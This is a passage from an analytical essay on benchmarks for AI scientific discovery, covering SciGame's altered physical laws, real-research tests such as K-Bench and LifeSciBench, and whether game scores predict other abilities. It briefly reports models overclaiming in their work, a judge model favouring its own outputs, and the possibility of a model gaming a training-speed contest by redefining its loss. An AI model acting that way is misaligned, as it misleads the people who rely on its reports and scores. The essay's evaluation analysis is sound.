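where L is the length of the string. The mass of the bob has no effect. One of the alterations multiplies the period by (m / 0.20 kg)^0.25, so that a heavier bob swings more slowly.

The model attempts each task under one of three protocols:

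- With no data, it has to answer from the task description and what it already knows.
- With fixed data, it receives the results of four experiments that the testers chose.
- With self-chosen experiments, it starts with nothing and requests measurements one at a time. At every step it must state at least two hypotheses, its confidence in each, and what each of them predicts.

The self-chosen protocol sets no limit on the number of experiments, but the model must continue until its confidence in one hypothesis reaches a threshold, and must then submit. A model that becomes confident too early therefore has to submit too early, so the score partly reflects whether the model's confidence is justified by its data.

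There are also two kinds of task. In identification, the model receives a formula that contains both versions of the law,

G = (1 − s) × original + s × altered

and only has to find out whether s is 0 or 1. In open discovery, it receives no candidate formula and has to construct its own.

### Three ways to score an answer

SciGame tests the submitted formula on inputs that the model hasn't seen. It first divides each error by a tolerance, which consists of a fixed amount plus a fraction of the true value:

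e = |predicted − true| / (a + λ × |true|)

The prediction score is then

S = 1 / (1 + mean of e)

Suppose the true law is the altered pendulum law, the model submits the textbook formula, and the tolerance is 0.01 seconds plus 1% of the true period. The tolerance and test inputs are invented.

| Test pendulum | True period (s) | Textbook prediction (s) | Tolerance (s) | Error in tolerances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
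| 1 m, 0.20 kg | 2.006 | 2.006 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 1 m, 0.80 kg | 2.837 | 2.006 | 0.038 | 21.7 |
| 0.25 m, 0.05 kg | 0.709 | 1.003 | 0.017 | 17.2 |

The mean error is about 13 times the tolerance, so S is 1/14, or 0.07. A formula that was always off by half the tolerance would score 1/1.5, or 0.67, and a perfect one would score 1.

SciGame also counts successes under two criteria. The weak criterion requires every error to be within the tolerance, so it can disagree with S. For example, a formula that is perfect on nine tests but misses the tenth by twice the tolerance fails despite an S of 0.83, while one that misses every test by exactly the tolerance passes with an S of 0.5. The strict criterion also requires the submitted expression to match the true one exactly.

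GPT-6 Astra, which is also one of the nine models tested, scores the explanation separately from 0 to 1. It is not shown whether the formula passed.

### What the models found

For open discovery with fixed data under the strict criterion, *SciGame*'s text reports average success rates of 58.6% on historical laws and 21.3% on recent ones. The averages for the nine models in its results table are somewhat lower, at 52.4% and 17.0%. No model found any of the altered historical laws in this setting, and the average success rate on altered recent laws was about 9%.

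With no data, the models averaged 30% on the original historical laws but found none of the recent ones. So recall accounts for much of the success on famous laws, and the recent papers are a better test of discovery.

When models chose their own experiments, GPT-6 Astra's strict success on altered recent laws rose from 9.7% to 16.7%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's success on unaltered recent laws fell from 20.8% to 6.9%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that choosing experiments helps strong models and harms weaker ones. The strict figures alone are limited evidence for this, since Astra improved from 7 to 12 successes in 72 episodes, with three attempts at each law. The changes were much larger under the weak criterion in the same tasks, with Astra rising from 30 to 71 successes and Terra falling from 46 to 19.

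Astra also had more data when it chose its own experiments. Most successful runs on the altered recent laws took between 9 and 64 experiments, compared with the four results in the fixed protocol. When Zhao and colleagues supplied eight fixed results, Astra met the weak criterion in 65.3% of episodes, compared with only 30.6% by the eighth step when it chose its own experiments. This second comparison instead favors the fixed results, because Astra didn't know it would be assessed at the eighth step. A fairer test would match each self-chosen run with a fixed set of results of the same size.

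Good explanations often accompanied wrong formulas. When GPT-5.6 Terra chose its own experiments on altered recent laws, its explanations scored 0.815 on average, but its average prediction score was 0.06 and its strict success rate was 1.4%. These results are compatible because the explanation score gives credit for correctly describing which inputs matter and in which direction, and for honestly stating what remains uncertain. For example, "The period grows with both length and mass" is a true and useful description of the altered pendulum, but it isn't enough to calculate a period.

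### Is it a failing to trust physics?

Zhao and colleagues attribute models' poor results on altered laws to familiar knowledge, which keeps the models from accepting new relations. A model that resists new relations for this reason isn't obviously being unscientific. A physicist whose pendulum slowed with a heavier bob would check for air resistance and a faulty clock long before doubting mechanics, and would nearly always be right. In 2011, the OPERA experiment in Italy measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Most physicists suspected an error, and the main cause turned out to be a badly connected cable.

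Models have less reason for this kind of caution in SciGame, because the prompt states that the laws may differ from familiar ones and the simulator has no random noise or faulty equipment. A measurement that contradicts the textbook law is therefore enough to reject it, but doesn't identify the law that should replace it. Four measurements can rule out the ordinary pendulum law and still fit many alternatives, so a failure in open discovery doesn't prove that the model kept to the old law.

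Identification tasks are a better test, because the altered law is already in the formula and the model only has to accept it. These are success rates on historical laws with four fixed results, under the weak criterion, in percent:

| Model | Identification, original | Identification, altered | Open discovery, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.0 | 45.0 | 15.0 |
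| Qwen3.7 Plus | 86.7 | 40.0 | 10.0 |

Astra accepted the altered law every time, so its difficulty in open discovery was finding the new formula. The other two models failed more than half the time, even when given the right answer and data that supported it. This looks like a real scientific failing, although part of it may be poor calculation. A model that can't work out s and falls back on the familiar law will still be right whenever the law is unaltered.

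Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures directly in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, sorting the errors of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, on NewtonBench and on a benchmark about enzyme reactions. In about a quarter of the failures on each, the model recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway. The most common error on NewtonBench, however, was a claim that the model's own data did not support.

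Another weakness of a benchmark that contains only altered laws is that a model could learn to expect the alterations. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) guards against this by including a room with ordinary physics and a decorative tile that has no effect on motion, while each of the other rooms changes one law. SciGame's original environments serve the same purpose. A scientifically competent model should do well in both ordinary and altered environments by relying on ordinary physics until the data contradict it.

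### What an exact formula adds

Switching between the strict and weak criteria changes the results more than switching models does. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's success rates (%) in open discovery.

| Laws | Fixed data, weak | Fixed data, strict | Self-chosen, weak | Self-chosen, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, original | 100.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 63.3 |
| Historical, altered | 20.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 | 1.7 |
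| Recent, original | 90.3 | 20.8 | 100.0 | 19.4 |
| Recent, altered | 41.7 | 9.7 | 98.6 | 16.7 |

Using its own experiments, Astra could accurately predict outcomes under nearly every altered law, but it rarely wrote down the exact formula. For recent laws, altering the relation made almost no difference to the scores for prediction or for exact formulas. The best models can therefore predict what happens under unfamiliar laws.

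The strict criterion tests whether a model has found the right form of a law, which the weak one can miss. Zhao and colleagues observe that strong models tend to fit polynomials, which can closely match a curve of a different form. SciGame's pendulums are between 0.2 and 2 metres long. A quadratic curve that matches the ordinary pendulum law at 0.2, 1.1 and 2 metres stays within 5% of the true period over that range, but for a 10-metre pendulum it predicts a period of −11.5 seconds instead of 6.3. The right formula keeps working outside the range of the data and is much easier to connect to other laws.

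But exactness is also an odd requirement for science. SciGame's pendulum law is an approximation for small swings. At a release angle of 10 degrees, a real pendulum takes about 0.2% longer to complete a swing than this law predicts. A model that included this correction would describe nature more accurately than the simulator does, but it would fail the strict criterion. Some of the recent relations are curves fitted to data. One predicts the force needed to cut a starch-based fluid using exponents of 0.968, 0.72 and 1.244, and there is no deeper reason for a model to arrive at those numbers.

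NewtonBench avoids some of this trouble by ignoring the values of constants when it compares formulas, because data rarely determine them exactly. *SciGame* does not describe a similar rule. If constants must also match there, a model that used 9.81 for the strength of gravity would fail the pendulum task, because the simulator uses 9.80665.

The strict scores also exaggerate the effect of familiarity. SciGame lists three changes for every historical law, often including a new interaction between two inputs, but only one or two for most recent laws. The score on the altered historical laws may be near zero because they are more complicated, rather than because the originals are famous.

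*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) scores the model's forecasts for experimental conditions it hasn't tried, instead of comparing formulas. If those conditions also lay outside the range of the earlier experiments, such a test would reject the quadratic pendulum formula and still accept the more accurate one.

### Are these still toy problems?

Simulated experiments avoid two parts of SciDA's objection. They have scientific content, and a program can compute the right prediction for any input, though some benchmarks also use a language model to judge formulas or explanations. They can still be criticized as toy problems on other grounds.

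Most of the simulators add no random error to their measurements, though SciGame rounds them. BoxingGym and DiscoverPhysics do include noise, and its effect depends on what the test requires. In NewtonBench, a tiny amount prevented models from recovering many exact formulas. In one DiscoverPhysics world with 26 particles, Claude Opus 4.7 still explained the physics well at 50% noise, because it recognised the problem and designed experiments to reduce it. In another world with only two particles, the quality of explanations fell sharply once noise exceeded 20%. Random noise is also the easiest kind of error to handle, since averaging repeated measurements reduces it. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds have no systematic instrument errors, which repetition would not reveal.

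The number of variables is usually small as well. SciGame's pendulum has three inputs, including the release angle, and many of SciGame's recent relations have one or two. This matters because, on PhysGym problems with ten or more variables, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini succeeded only when given the full description, which let them derive the answer without relying on experiments. Real biological systems can have thousands of relevant variables, and a researcher rarely knows in advance which they are.

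The models are also told what form the answer will take. In SciGame, it is a formula built from a fixed list of operations, with one expression for each predicted quantity. DiscoverPhysics is less restrictive, and the strongest models fail most often in worlds where they would have to hypothesize something that isn't described in the interface, such as an invisible particle.

Experiments on clean systems with few variables can be scientific. Galileo studied balls rolling down a slope because free fall was too quick to time, and he measured time by weighing the water that flowed from a vessel. SciGame includes this experiment among its historical laws. The model sets the distance, the slope and the mass of the ball, and the program returns the weight of the water in grams. Finding the formula from these measurements takes skill, and in the altered version the model can't rely on memory alone.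 But SciGame supplies the ideas of using a slope and weighing water, which Galileo had to think of himself.

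## The case for testing models on real research tasks

Unlike a model in SciGame, researchers usually have to decide what to ask, which data are relevant and when an answer is good enough. Some benchmark makers therefore argue that a test of scientific competence should consist of scientific work. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares exam-style tests to university courses, where top marks don't make someone a great researcher.

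Games and question sets usually test a few abilities at a time, on the assumption that a model with all the abilities research requires can also combine them. If that assumption is wrong, high scores on these tests are weak evidence that a model can do research.

### When the parts don't add up

Song and colleagues tested the assumption. Experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics defined 43 types of problem from their research, such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction, and assembled 1,125 questions about them. The team then gave several models eight whole projects that draw on the same skills. In a typical project, the model proposes candidates such as molecules, a program computes their properties, and the model uses the results to propose better ones.

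The questions were harder than those in the usual science tests. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 86% on GPQA Diamond but only 60% to 75% on the new questions, depending on the field. Its scores also varied widely within chemistry, with 85% on planning how to make a molecule and 23% on working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum, a record of how its atoms respond in a magnetic field.

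Models that did well on the questions often did well in the matching projects, with some striking exceptions. One project was to find the most polarisable of 1.37 million metal compounds, the one whose electrons an electric field displaces most easily. No model did well on questions about such compounds, yet GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all found the best one within 100 suggestions. A hundred random picks would include it about once in 13,700 tries. Another project was to plan complete routes for making a molecule. The models had scored well on questions about the individual reactions, but their routes often contained invalid molecules or steps, and the models did no better than older specialised programs. GPT-4o, one of the oldest models in the study, did best among the language models in this project.

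So a model's score on parts of a project can underestimate as well as overestimate how well it does on the whole. But eight projects are a small sample, and the team used the same search procedure for all of them. That procedure carried the best candidates into the next round, which helped find the metal compound. A program also replaced the laboratory, so these projects resemble SciGame more than a chemist's daily work.

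### Tasks that working scientists wrote

OpenAI released *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) in June 2026. Its 750 tasks resemble the work of the 173 scientists who wrote them, all of whom have doctorates and industry experience. More than half come with files or links, such as gene sequences, microscope images or instrument readings. The model replies once to each task, and an automated grader checks the reply against about 25 criteria written for that task. A reply passes if it earns at least 70% of the points.

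GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised model for the life sciences, had the highest pass rate, at 36.1%. There were 171 tasks that none of the five models tested ever passed. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but 28.1% of those with files or links, so a text-only test would have made it look considerably more useful. All five models predate the GPT-6 family. OpenAI made three of them and also built the benchmark.

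One published example shows how hard such work is to grade. The model receives measurements of gene activity at many spots on a slice of cervical cancer. It has to sort the spots into four groups, identify the cells in each, and recommend the one or two most promising targeted therapies. The criteria award 30 points for the analysis of the tissue and 25 for the recommendation. The rest are for naming five possible drug targets and giving figures on each. One target is worth 9 points, and if the other four are worth the same, the total is 100.

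A model that analyses the tissue perfectly and recommends therapies for the two targets the criteria favour earns 30 + 18 + 25 = 73 points and barely passes. If it recommends only one of them, NECTIN4, it earns 30 + 9 + 14 = 53 points and fails, even though the instructions allow a single recommendation. A model that also lists targets it wouldn't recommend will score higher. So written criteria can reject a legitimate answer, much as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected working programs.

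### Requests that scientists sent

Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) built *K-Bench* from real requests to an AI agent for scientists. They work for K-Dense, the company that runs the agent, and drew 200 sessions at random from about 18,000 in the company's records. They kept each user's first message, word for word, with any attached files. A typical request might contain gene-activity counts and ask which genes differ between two conditions. After the researchers removed 22 sessions that at least one model had refused or failed to complete, 178 requests remained. Nine models worked on each request once, in August 2026, with the same tools for running code, editing files and searching the web.

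These requests have no answer key. Three language models judged each run by opening the files it produced and scoring the work from 0 to 10, overall and on up to eight aspects. A score of 8 means a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

The judges' most common criticism was overclaiming, which they noted in 31.4% of assessments. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 68% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. All nine models scored higher for communication than for scientific accuracy, with averages of 7.33 and 6.22. These findings are the best argument for realistic tasks, because most game scores, like Wordle's, don't penalise overconfidence.

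The weakness of K-Bench is the judging. These are the average overall scores that each judge gave the top two models:

| Judge | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 6.40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 8.20 | 8.29 |
| All three | 8.04 | 7.62 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads the benchmark only because it was one of the judges. The other two both preferred Claude, by small margins. Brueckner and colleagues had hidden the models' names, but a judge may still recognise its own style. They measured the effect as

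self-preference = (own score − score for others) − (own score by peers − peers' score for others)

where the first bracket contains the averages that a judge gave to itself and to the other models, and the second contains the averages that the other two judges gave to the same models. This removes differences in strictness and in the quality of the work. The result was 0.83 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, about twice its lead over Claude, and 0.11 for Grok 4.5.

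The judges ranked the nine models in nearly the same order overall, so K-Bench can separate strong models from weak ones. It can't establish whether any of them does acceptable work. No model averaged 8 or more on GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, but two did on each of the other judges' scores. No human scored any of the runs, so we don't know which models' work a scientist would have accepted.

K-Bench also omits follow-up conversation, because Brueckner and colleagues discarded everything after the user's first message. A model that sensibly asks what a vague request means therefore never gets the reply it could get in real use. LifeSciBench has the same limitation.

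### Open problems as benchmarks

*Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) proposes benchmarks whose objective is itself a scientific goal, so that a record score is a contribution to the field. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors of a fixed type. The model must reach a loss of 3.28, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Between June 2024 and August 2025, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to just under three.

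Jin and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the fastest known training program and had it suggest changes. Another program ran each new version, recorded its speed and loss, and returned the most promising versions to o3 for further work. After about 900 versions, the best training time had fallen from 175.2 to 172.68 seconds. The main improvement came from storing some of the largest tables of numbers in the model being trained at lower precision.

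A leaked answer key can't inflate such a score, because nobody knows the best solution in advance. But the score is still an awkward measure of a model's ability. The gain of 2.5 seconds is only 1.4%, and the fastest of hundreds of timings is partly due to luck, so a fair comparison would time the winning program repeatedly. Each new record is also harder to beat than the last, so a model tested in 2027 would face a harder task than o3 did.

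A model can also improve its score without improving the science, for example by redefining the loss so that the same bad predictions score better. To prevent this, the test program inserts its own loss function and data whenever it runs a submission. This also rules out honest innovations in the loss function, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. Although the task has a real scientific goal, they had to give up some realism to get a score they could trust.

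### What a laboratory result measures

A laboratory experiment is the most direct test of a scientific proposal because the outcome doesn't depend on a judge's opinion or a simulator's assumptions. In November 2026, OpenAI reported such a test in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five target proteins. An outside company, Onava, tested 322 designs and detected binding in 35 (10.9%), according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构* (凤凰网, 2026).

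This figure is the success rate of a whole chain of programs. GPT-6.2 worked out a three-dimensional shape for each protein. Specialised models then supplied a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, meant to fold into that shape, and selected the candidates for testing. Better selection would have raised the success rate even if GPT-6.2's designs had been the same. OpenAI could measure GPT-6.2's contribution by putting shapes from another source through the same steps and comparing the results.

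One possible source of comparison is RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model whose original paper reports a success rate of 19%. That figure can't be fairly compared with GPT-6.2's 10.9% because it comes from a separate experiment. The choice of targets alone can change the result a great deal. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (oaoage, 2026) lists 18 successes on the target IL-17A and only one on TrkA.

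Success rates also depend on the starting point. In a second experiment, OpenAI's models redesigned the binding loops of existing antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 new versions bound their target. The models were modifying molecules that already worked, so this 70% success rate doesn't mean that they had become six times better at designing proteins.

Companies can also choose what to count. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude's designs succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. By the same measure, GPT-6.2 succeeded against five out of five. A target counts as a success if at least one design binds it, so the result depends heavily on how many designs are tested. OpenAI tested about 64 per target. If each had an independent 5% chance of binding, at least one would bind 96% of the time.

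Binding is also only an early step towards a useful drug. A protein that binds its target may bind other molecules, fall apart in the body or have no medical effect, and OpenAI leaves these questions to later tests. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that run physical experiments, recommends counting actions, valid experiments, whole campaigns and confirmed claims separately. GPT-6.2's 35 successes are positive experimental results rather than confirmed discoveries of useful proteins.

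### The reply from makers of controlled tests

People who prefer controlled tests can agree that real research is the ultimate goal and still object that real tasks are a poor way to measure models. Such tasks are slow and expensive, their answers may be public or wrong, and a failure can be hard to explain.

Cost is a strong objection to laboratory work and to tests that experts write. LifeSciBench, for example, needed 453 expert reviewers in addition to its 173 authors. The objection is weaker for K-Bench, where running nine models on 178 requests cost $3,649 and judging the results cost $997, or about $2.90 per run including judging. K-Bench's requests are kept secret because they contain users' private material. This protects the test from contamination, but it also prevents other researchers from testing a new model or checking the judges' work.

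Diagnosing failures is harder, because when a protein fails to bind, the cause could be its shape, its sequence or a mistake in the laboratory. Xu and colleagues point out more generally that a single score can't show whether an experiment was badly chosen or badly executed. To help with diagnosis, K-Bench's judges label faults, but they often disagree. At least one judge found overclaiming in 54.4% of the runs, while all three found it in only 12.9%.

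*InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026) adds that tests based on published studies inherit the biases of publishing. Journals favour clean, positive findings, so these tests contain few questions that the data can't answer, and a model that always answers confidently loses few points. Models may also know the published conclusion already, or reject a correct answer because it conflicts with what they have read.

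Their benchmark, released in April 2026, avoids these biases by using invented research projects. A program and a small language model start from a seed and generate a project's folders, its data files and the formulas that relate its variables. Another program writes questions and computes the answers. In one project about fermentation, a model might have to find the median amount of glucose left at a certain temperature and acidity. If no experiment matches those conditions, the correct response is that the question has no answer.

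GPT-5.4 did best on a sample of 500 questions, answering 49.2% correctly, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 43.7%. Three smaller open models scored between 24% and 30%. Bentham and Srikumar give margins of error of only 0.2 points, which can't include the error from sampling the questions. With 500 questions, sampling error alone adds about 4 points in either direction.

The paper describes unanswerable questions as a major weakness, and uses precision and recall to measure how well models recognise them. Precision is the share of a model's "unanswerable" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that it recognises. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored between 80% and 83% on each measure, so they missed almost one unanswerable question in five. That is too many for a research assistant, but the scores are much higher than the two models' overall accuracy.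 The open models had high precision but low recall, so they usually answered questions that had no answer.

A manual check of 100 errors per model found that all five models often selected the wrong files or rows. The low overall scores therefore partly reflect difficulty handling data, and a model that makes such a mistake may never get as far as judging whether the evidence is sufficient.

The argument about publication bias applies to tests built from published papers, but it applies less to K-Bench, because users can send requests that no data could settle and the judges can penalise a model for pretending otherwise. But the judges have to decide whether a question was answerable, while Bentham and Srikumar know this from how they built their data. The drawback is that their formulas were made up by a small language model. In their survey, 19 experts found the generated projects plausible,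 but covered only 6 of the 22 fields. Bentham and Srikumar describe the benchmark's main advantage as "control rather than realism" and warn against treating a high score as evidence of broad scientific competence.

### Control against realism

The table compares a typical item from three of the benchmarks.

| | KORGym game | SciGame task | K-Bench request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Running the model; a program grades the result | Running the model, plus a second model to grade explanations | About $2.90 per run, including three judges |
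| Exactness of grading | Exact | Exact for formulas and predictions, but not for explanations | Judges differ by 1.5 points out of 10 on scientific accuracy, on average |
| Contamination | New instances, but often familiar games | Altered laws and recent findings limit recall | Low, because the requests are private |
| Realism | Little resemblance to research | Scientific laws in a clean simulation | Real requests and files, but no follow-up messages |

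KORGym and SciGame can give exact scores because someone defined the correct result in advance. In research, part of the work is deciding what would count as a good result, so a test that includes this step will need some form of judgement. Better judges can reduce the problems with relying on judgement. K-Bench, for instance, could exclude the tested models from its panel and have scientists score a sample of the runs to see what work they would accept.

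Controlled tests can also help explain failures on realistic ones. In K-Bench, weaker models scored 1.3 to 1.5 points lower on requests with attached files, while the strongest lost almost nothing. The errors in InfiniteScienceGym suggest that the weaker models may be picking the wrong files or rows. Testers could check this by giving those models the same requests with only the relevant data attached. If their scores rose to the level they reach without attachments, selecting the data was probably the problem.

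## Whether game scores predict ability outside games

If models that win games also do better research, developers could use game scores as an easy way to predict research ability, even though games don't resemble research. A road-sign quiz can similarly predict safe driving without measuring it.

KORGym predicts that reasoning in games will carry over to other work, while SciDA denies that games can accurately assess scientific problem-solving.

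Researchers have looked for a link between game scores and other abilities in two ways. Some test many models on games and on other tasks, and check whether the same models do well on both. Others train a model on a game, or put a solved game in its prompt, and check whether it improves at something else. A correlation between scores can be useful for prediction even if the two tasks share no skill. Among schoolchildren, for example, height correlates with vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words, but teaching children new words doesn't make them taller. The second method tests for a shared skill more directly, but it doesn't show how well game scores predict the ranking of different models on other tasks.

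### Puzzles and real images

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Game2Real-Bench*, compared games with real-world tasks in October 2026. They tested 25 models that accept images on 1,000 questions about 18 kinds of puzzle and 400 questions about real photographs and videos. Both sets cover four abilities:

- Fine perception means noticing small visual details, such as which tile is missing from a picture.
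- Spatial reasoning includes working out which face of a cube ends up on top after a series of rolls.
- Constraint reasoning means finding a solution that satisfies several rules at once, as in a logic puzzle.
- Planning means choosing actions while keeping track of how they change the scene.

The researchers matched puzzles to real tasks by the reasoning they require, not by how they look. Some of the real-task questions are about the steps in videos of people assembling IKEA furniture. For both the puzzles and the real tasks, the model answers a question about images instead of playing a game turn by turn.

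The correlation between the models' puzzle and real-world scores was 0.935, and the rank correlation was the same. With 25 models, the confidence interval is about 0.86 to 0.97, so the link is very unlikely to be due to chance. The puzzles also separated the models more widely than the real-world tests did. In constraint reasoning, for example, the best proprietary model beat the best open one by 39 points on puzzles and by about 16 on real images.

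A developer choosing between leading models would learn less from the puzzles. These are the averages over the four abilities for the top four models, in percent:

| Model | Puzzles | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 49.8 | 58.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 15 points on puzzles but comes second on real images, where Qwen3.8-27B overtakes Claude. The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.6. With only four models, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about one time in five. The real-image questions test vision, not science, so even a perfect correlation would be weak evidence that puzzle scores predict research ability.

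### The problem of general ability

The 25 models range from small ones with 2 billion parameters to the leading proprietary systems. A strong model tends to do better than a weak one at nearly everything, so general ability can produce a high correlation between two tests, just as age produces a correlation between children's height and vocabulary.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that a model's score on each test is its general ability plus a part specific to that test, and that the two specific parts are unrelated. The correlation between the tests is then

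r = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of general ability among the models and E is the variance of each specific part. If general ability has a standard deviation of 15 points and the specific parts have one of 4, r is 225 / (225 + 16) = 0.93. If the tester includes only models of similar ability, so that its standard deviation is also 4, r falls to 16 / (16 + 16) = 0.5. The tests are the same in both cases, and they share nothing except general ability.

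The scores published by Liu and colleagues can be used to check whether the puzzles measure anything more specific. If the perception puzzles measure perception, they should predict perception of real images better than the other puzzles do. The table gives the rank correlations across all 25 models, with the matching pairs in bold.

| Real images | Perception puzzles | Spatial puzzles | Constraint puzzles | Planning puzzles |
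|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | **0.76** | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.81 | **0.85** | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Constraint reasoning | 0.78 | 0.80 | **0.82** | 0.75 |
| Planning | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.81 | **0.85** |

The matching pairs average 0.82 and the others 0.79, so the choice of puzzles makes little difference. The constraint puzzles predict perception of real images better than the perception puzzles do. Planning shows the clearest sign of a specific link, since the planning puzzles predict real planning better than the other puzzles do. Each real-world score comes from only about 100 questions, so noise could hide other specific links, but the overall pattern is what general ability would produce.

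Comparing only models of similar size doesn't solve the problem. Among the eleven models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the rank correlation between average puzzle and real-world scores is still about 0.8, so size can't be the whole explanation. But models of the same size can differ greatly in ability. Qwen3.5-4B scored 31.7% overall, higher than ten of those eleven larger models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.3% with its reasoning mode off and 69.8% with it on, although its size presumably didn't change.

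Language models' scores on different benchmarks are often highly correlated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put the figure at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with 40% to 60% for human intelligence tests. Scores on KORGym's games showed the same pattern.

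Scores on quite different tests can therefore correlate as strongly as scores on puzzles and real images do. *SimBench* (2025) tests how well models simulate human behaviour, and its scores correlate at 0.939 with those on MMLU-Pro, an academic test. Few people would conclude from this that MMLU-Pro measures the ability to simulate human behaviour.

A game score also needs to improve on forecasts that developers can already make without it. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used five known benchmark scores to predict a new model's remaining ones, with a median error of 4.83 points across 27 newly released models. A game score that only tracks general ability would add little to such a forecast.

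General ability doesn't determine every score. SimBench has a correlation of only 0.479 with a test of competition mathematics. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the predecessors of ARC-AGI-3, did not necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Among interactive benchmarks, CausalGame, which tests causal reasoning, correlates only weakly with other benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3 even though it is strong in mathematics. Such games measure something that the usual benchmarks miss, but it may not matter for research, because a test can also disagree with others if it is noisy or measures a skill that nobody needs.

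### Which abilities does a video game test?

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) tried to identify which abilities particular games require. The researchers ranked eight models on Super Mario Bros., Tetris, Sokoban, Candy Crush, 2048 and the courtroom drama Ace Attorney, then compared these rankings with the models' rankings on 20 other benchmarks. Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, correlated strongly with mathematics and programming benchmarks. Ace Attorney correlated strongly with a language test, as one might expect from a game that is mostly dialogue. The researchers left Super Mario Bros. out of the main correlation analysis because its results varied too much between runs.

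These findings are plausible, but eight models are too few to support them. With 20 benchmarks and five games, there are 100 correlations, and some will be high by chance. The table of rankings in the paper's appendix also contains an error. It states that 1 is the best rank, but this would place GPT-4o first in competition mathematics and o3, a much stronger reasoning model, seventh. Reversing the order doesn't fix the problem, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then come first. The column headings are probably wrong, so readers can't use the table to check the correlations.

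The team also predicted how models ranked in each game from a weighted sum of their results on five kinds of benchmark: language, physics, vision, mathematics and programming. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.83 to 0.93 for four games, but below 0.3 for Super Mario Bros. and 2048.

The four high figures are weaker evidence than they appear to be. An ordinary regression with five predictors and a constant fits six adjustable numbers to data from only eight models. Even if the predictors were unrelated to the game, they would on average account for 5/7 of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. All the published weights are zero or positive, so the method may have ruled out negative ones, which would reduce the fit expected by chance.

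The weights also depend heavily on which benchmarks the sum includes. The weight of mathematics for Tetris fell from 1.98 in the main analysis to 0.005 when the researchers replaced language and physics with general knowledge and puzzles. The same change raised the correlation for 2048 from 0.25 to 0.73. So the analysis can't establish that Tetris requires mathematical ability, or that 2048 has little in common with other tests.

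### What practice at games improves

The training experiments in *lmgame-Bench* are more informative. The team trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on a simplified Sokoban and another on a simplified Tetris, then tested both on other tasks. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to restack blocks; in WebShop, it looks for a product in a simulated online shop; in GSM8K, it solves school mathematics problems; and in BIRD, it turns questions into database queries. The table shows success rates in percent.

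| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, same board size | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one type of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, shown as a diagram | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| Blocksworld, described in English | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on one game helped with the other game and with some planning tasks, but not with mathematics or database queries. The model already solved nearly 90% of GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark, so it had little room to improve there. On BIRD, the database query benchmark, both copies of the model got worse.

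*lmgame-Bench* interprets the gains as a transfer of spatial reasoning and planning. The two Blocksworld rows suggest that the model may have learned something narrower, mainly how to read layouts made of text symbols, which is also how it saw Sokoban. Sokoban practice tripled its success rate on Blocksworld problems shown as diagrams but made no difference when the same problems were described in English.

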